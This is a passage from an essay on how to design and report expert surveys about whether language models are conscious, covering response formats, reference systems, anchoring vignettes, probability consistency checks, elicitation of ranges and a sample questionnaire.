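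Some evidence points the other way. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, fitted a statistical model to answers from the same long-running American study that Hudomiet and colleagues used. On three of four questions, rounding could explain almost all the 50% answers, as when someone who thinks 46% writes 50%. This doesn't show that rounding did produce those answers, and people who were asked directly often said they were unsure.

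All these respondents were members of the public. People who struggle with numbers answer 50% more often, so experts may do it less. But experts on machine consciousness have less to go on than people guessing share prices, which may make them do it more.

One remedy is to replace the empty box with a line from 0% to 100% on which people click. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, compared the two with 5,366 Dutch respondents. The line reduced the share of 50% answers by ten percentage points, partly because it recorded two decimal places, so someone aiming for 50 could land on 50.31. After rounding to whole numbers, the reduction was four points. Clicked answers were related to people's health and behaviour at least as closely as typed ones. But earlier research had suggested that people who would have typed 50% to mean "no idea" may click anywhere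 on the line, in which case the line only makes them harder to identify.

A follow-up question after each main estimate is therefore more useful. Respondents could say whether their number is a fairly good estimate, whether they have no idea, or whether they think nobody can know. Gouret's results are a reason to ask this whatever number they give, not just when they answer 50%. The organiser should publish results with and without the "no idea" answers, but should not delete the "nobody can know" answers, because they may reflect a considered view about consciousness.

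To measure very small probabilities, the survey could also show people who click below 1% a second line that enlarges the range from 0% to 1%. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, an earlier study found that this made answers about rare events better predictors of attitudes and behaviour. Only people who have already chosen a tiny number would see the second line, so it shouldn't lead anyone else to give a very small answer.

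### Reference systems

Two experts who both give a language model a 10% chance may agree about very little. To find out, the organiser can have everyone judge the same set of other systems: a newborn infant, a fish, an insect, the early chatbot ELIZA and a simulation of a human brain. Here are two invented experts:

| Chance of being conscious | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | 99% | 85% |
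| Fish | 90% | 15% |
| Insect | 60% | 2% |
| ELIZA | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Language model | 10% | 10% |
| Brain simulation | 20% | 90% |

Expert A thinks an insect is six times as likely to be conscious as the language model, while Expert B thinks the model is five times as likely as the insect. A seems to care about biology, and B about complex information processing. We couldn't have seen this difference from their identical answers of 10% alone.

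The idea resembles the method of anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray and colleagues (2004) describe in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They wanted to compare how much say people in different countries have in politics, but "a lot of say" can mean different things to different people. Respondents therefore rated themselves and several imaginary people on the same five-point scale. All the imaginary people lack clean water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

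Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in how people rate Moses should reflect how they use the scale. King and colleagues then replace each person's self-rating with its position among that person's ratings of the characters. People who rate themselves below Moses get a 1, those who rate themselves the same as Moses get a 2, those between Moses and Jane get a 3, and so on up to 7 for those above Alison.

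Researchers tested this correction in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. There is no exact measure of political influence to check the result against, but Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office, and nothing similar had happened in China.

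The method depends on two assumptions. "Response consistency" means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. "Vignette equivalence" means that everyone understands each story's situation the same way, apart from random error. Either assumption can fail, and *Slipping anchor?* proposes statistical tests for both. Researchers often try to secure response consistency by giving the characters the same age and sex as the respondent, but *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) reports that this sometimes seems not to work.

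Vignette equivalence would fail in a survey on consciousness. Expert A gives a fish 90% and Expert B gives it 15% because they disagree about fish, not because they use percentages differently. King and colleagues' correction would give Expert A a 3 for the language model (between ELIZA and the insect) and Expert B a 5 (between the insect and the fish). This would make a disagreement about animals look like a disagreement about the language model. King and colleagues warn that no procedure can make answers comparable if the concept means different things to different groups.

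Response consistency is also doubtful, because someone might trust intuition about a fish but demand proof before giving a machine more than 1%. The organiser should therefore publish the reference ratings next to the ratings of the language model, but not use them to adjust anyone's answer. The organiser can also use the ratings of the infant and ELIZA to spot misunderstandings, because an expert who gives ELIZA 40% has either misread the question or holds a very unusual view.

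### Parts and whole

Experts should also estimate the parts of the answer separately. Take an expert who gives computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, a probability of 0.4. If it is true, the expert thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a certain language model is conscious, and if it is false, a 0.01 chance. Together, these imply

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.126

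Suppose the same expert, asked directly, gives the model a probability of 0.02. The four numbers are then inconsistent, so at least one has to change. The expert could raise the direct answer to about 0.13. To keep it at 0.02, they would have to lower either the 0.4 or the 0.3 to about 0.035. Lowering the 0.01 to zero wouldn't be enough, because 0.4 times 0.3 is already 0.12.

A computer can make this check while the expert is still answering, show the implied figure and prompt the expert to choose which number to change. It shouldn't suggest that the calculated figure is the right one, because the evidence on whether splitting a question improves estimates is mixed, and a strong sense that the model isn't conscious could be a good reason to reconsider the 0.3. The organiser should keep both the original and revised answers, since the size of the original conflict shows how settled the expert's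 view was. Half of the respondents should estimate the parts first and the other half should estimate the whole first, in case the order affects their answers.

Such conflicts are common among the public. In the share-price survey, Hudomiet and colleagues found that nearly 17% of pairs of answers broke the laws of probability. For example, some people said shares were more likely to rise by at least a certain percentage than to rise at all. Experts would probably do better, but consistent answers can still be wrong, since a person who is certain that only carbon-based things can be conscious will pass every check even if that view is wrong.

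### Order, ranges and reasons

The organiser should randomise the order of the questions and use at least two response formats, such as percentages and odds. This shows how much order and format affect the results, but only if the groups are large enough. With 600 respondents whose answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison of two halves can reliably detect a difference of about seven points. Within one stratum of 150, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more. Testing two or three important variations is therefore better than testing a dozen.

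A single number may also be the wrong way to express an expert's uncertainty. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, one urn contains five red and five blue balls, and another contains ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a 50% chance in both. Yet they would rather bet on red from the first urn, and no single set of probabilities can explain both attitudes.

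In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) gave 29 climate scientists similar choices about how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Five (17%) made choices that no single probability could describe. Three of these five were among the nine who had done the same with the urns, which is weak evidence that dislike of unknown odds, not carelessness, caused their choices. Climate scientists have studied this quantity for decades, so the share would probably be higher among experts asked about machine consciousness.

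Respondents should therefore give a range as well as a best estimate. An expert who answers "10%, and I could defend anything from 8% to 12%" is much surer of that estimate than one who answers "10%, and I could defend anything from 0.1% to 70%". Gouret also recommends asking for ranges on yes-or-no questions, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people assessing catastrophic risks from AI needn't ask experts only for probabilities. A wide range can still be informative, since an expert who answers "between 0.1% and 5%" has ruled out every probability above 5%.

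Asking experts for a range may prompt them to invent one. Millner and colleagues would first use choices between bets to check whether a single probability is inadequate. Nobody could settle a bet on machine consciousness, but an organiser could ask about a hypothetical one. For example, an expert who has said 10% could choose between winning $50 if an all-knowing referee rules that the model is conscious and winning $50 if they draw a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 100. An expert who prefers the urn, and would also prefer an urn with 90 red balls to a bet that the model isn't conscious, doesn't have a single probability in mind.

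Experts should give their first answers privately. Hanea and Nane note that bringing experts together can clear up ambiguities but can also lead to halo effects and let dominant people take over. The organiser can get much of the benefit of discussion by circulating written reasons without names and then inviting everyone to answer again. An editor should choose reasons that make the best case for each main position, because otherwise the most common view would get the most space. In a small field, people may still recognise a colleague's argument. The organiser should publish both rounds, since changes in the second may reflect good arguments or a wish to conform.

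Caviola and Saad asked for written reasons partly because they thought the numbers needed cautious interpretation. They also hoped that having to give a number would make respondents think harder about their reasons, which is a good argument for asking for both, even if readers use only the reasons.

Researchers should then repeat the survey, perhaps once a year, with the original respondents and some new ones. Monthly waves like those of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* would be too frequent, because theories of consciousness change more slowly than AI products. Each wave should include the latest language model and the model from the first wave. Because the old model will not have changed, new answers about it must come from new evidence or changed opinions. Suppose experts gave the old model a 10% chance of being conscious in the first wave. If they later give the new model 20% and the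 old one still 10%, they think the systems have changed, whereas 20% for both would mean that the experts have changed their minds.

### Seed questions about rival theories

Supporters of rival theories of consciousness sometimes plan experiments together and agree in advance on what each theory predicts. These experiments could supply seed questions. Before the results come out, respondents could estimate, for instance, how long activity in a certain brain area will last after a picture appears. Anyone involved in the experiment would have to skip the question.

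Scores on such questions would still be a poor basis for weighting answers about machines. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who are good at one kind of task will be good at another, and they write that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate even to neighbouring subjects. Language models and the human visual cortex are much less closely related than that. Hanea and Nane also suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, for projects that span several disciplines. That would be fairer to engineers, but there would be no common score for comparing them with neuroscientists.

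The experiments are also useful in a way that doesn't require skill to transfer. Respondents can say in advance how each possible result would change their credence in a theory and in the consciousness of the language model. Suppose a researcher gives global workspace theory 40% and expects a certain result to lower this to 20%. If that result occurs and the researcher still says 40% a year later, the organiser can ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a flaw in the experiment. But if most supporters of a theory don't update as they had predicted, readers learn something about how much those supporters' opinions depend on evidence. If respondents don't change their answers about machines at all, the experiment was probably irrelevant to those answers.

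### Reporting the results

Suppose 60 experts put the probability that a language model is conscious at about 2% and 40 put it at about 60%. The mean is about 25% and the median about 2%, and neither figure shows that opinion is split. The organiser should publish a chart of all the answers and describe the two clusters, including how their members differ in field, view of computational functionalism and ratings of the fish and the brain simulation. Clusters can appear by chance or because the analyst looked for them, so the organiser should announce the method for finding them before collecting the data.

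Journalists will want one number, and if the organiser doesn't provide it, someone else will calculate it. Any pooled figure should therefore appear with alternatives:

| Weighting of the two clusters | Pooled mean |
|---|---|
| Each respondent counts equally | 25% |
| Each cluster counts equally | 31% |
| Adjusted to a field in which 80% of people belong to the lower cluster | 14% |

If the figures are far apart, as they are here, the choice of weights matters more than any single result.

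The organiser should also publish the exact wording, how many people chose each non-numerical answer, and a sentence that others can safely quote. Even careful readers confuse a probability with a share of people. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the AI researchers' median probability of AI consciousness was 25% within ten years and 70% by 2100. Schwitzgebel reports these figures as the percentages of researchers who expected it by those dates. "The typical respondent gave AI consciousness within ten years a one-in-four chance" would have been harder to misread.

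Other researchers can try their own weightings only if the organiser publishes the individual answers. In a small stratum, a respondent's field, country and seniority may be enough to identify them, so the organiser may have to publish some of these details only in broad categories.

### A sample questionnaire

Respondents would first read this definition: "Conscious" means having experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing red or silently humming a tune. Any experience counts, however faint or brief. Being conscious is different from being intelligent or able to talk about oneself.

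1. For each of these systems, divide 100 points among "conscious", "not conscious" and "no fact of the matter", or tick "cannot judge" and say why: a newborn infant, a zebrafish, a honeybee, ELIZA, [named language model and version, on a stated date] during one conversation, and a complete simulation of an adult human brain on an ordinary computer.
2. What are the lowest and highest probabilities that you could defend for the named language model being conscious?
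3. Is your answer about the model a fairly good estimate, do you have no idea, or do you think nobody can know?
4. How likely is it that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of?
5. Suppose it is enough. How likely is it that the named model is conscious?
6. Suppose it is not enough. How likely is it that the named model is conscious?
7. How likely is it that a conscious AI system running on conventional computer chips will exist by the end of 2035? By the end of 2050? Never? If you gave "never" more than 0%, how much of that is because such a system is impossible, and how much because nobody will build one?
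8. [Description of a forthcoming experiment.] How likely is each result, and how would each change your answers to questions 4 and 5?
9. What will be the median answer in your field for the named model?
10. What are your main reasons? We may show them to other respondents without your name.

The organiser would randomise the order of the systems in question 1 and put questions 4 to 6 first for half the respondents. In question 9, respondents would predict their peers' answers.

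### Can such a survey be evidence of anything?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that good design adds nothing to a survey of people who don't know the answer. Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know whether near-future AI systems will be conscious, and that society will have to decide how to treat these systems before anyone knows. If experts would give the same answers whether or not a language model had experiences, their average answer is not evidence about whether it has them.

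The critic is right about the pooled number, but a survey can be evidence about other things. Schwitzgebel also uses expert opinion to argue that the answer isn't obvious. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and a colleague argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. In 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. Other prominent researchers think it is far off or impossible. Schwitzgebel reasons that if either side had a simple, decisive argument, these people would be unlikely to have all missed it.

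This argument requires only that experts would notice a simple mistake, not that they know the answer. A whole field can miss a simple mistake if its members share an assumption, as astrologers do. The risk is smaller when the experts come from several fields and defend rival theories, because they have a strong incentive to expose each other's mistakes. A list of famous names is weak support because whoever compiles it can pick names that suit the argument. A survey with a published sampling frame and separate strata would show whether the disagreement is widespread within fields or confined to a few well-known people.

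Some of the separate answers can also be evidence about the machine. Engineers who judge whether a model broadcasts information internally would answer differently if the model worked differently, which may not be true of verdicts on whether it is conscious.

Knowing the parts also shows which research could change an expert's mind. The expert whose answers implied 0.126 would move to 0.3 if computational functionalism proved true and to 0.01 if it proved false. If researchers showed that the model did everything a computational functionalist could require, the expert would move to about 0.41, and if they showed that it didn't, to below 0.01. For this expert, studying the model would be at least as informative as settling the philosophical dispute, and probably easier. An expert who gives computational functionalism only a 2% chance would learn little from the same study. A funding agency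 could use the survey to see how many experts of each kind there are.
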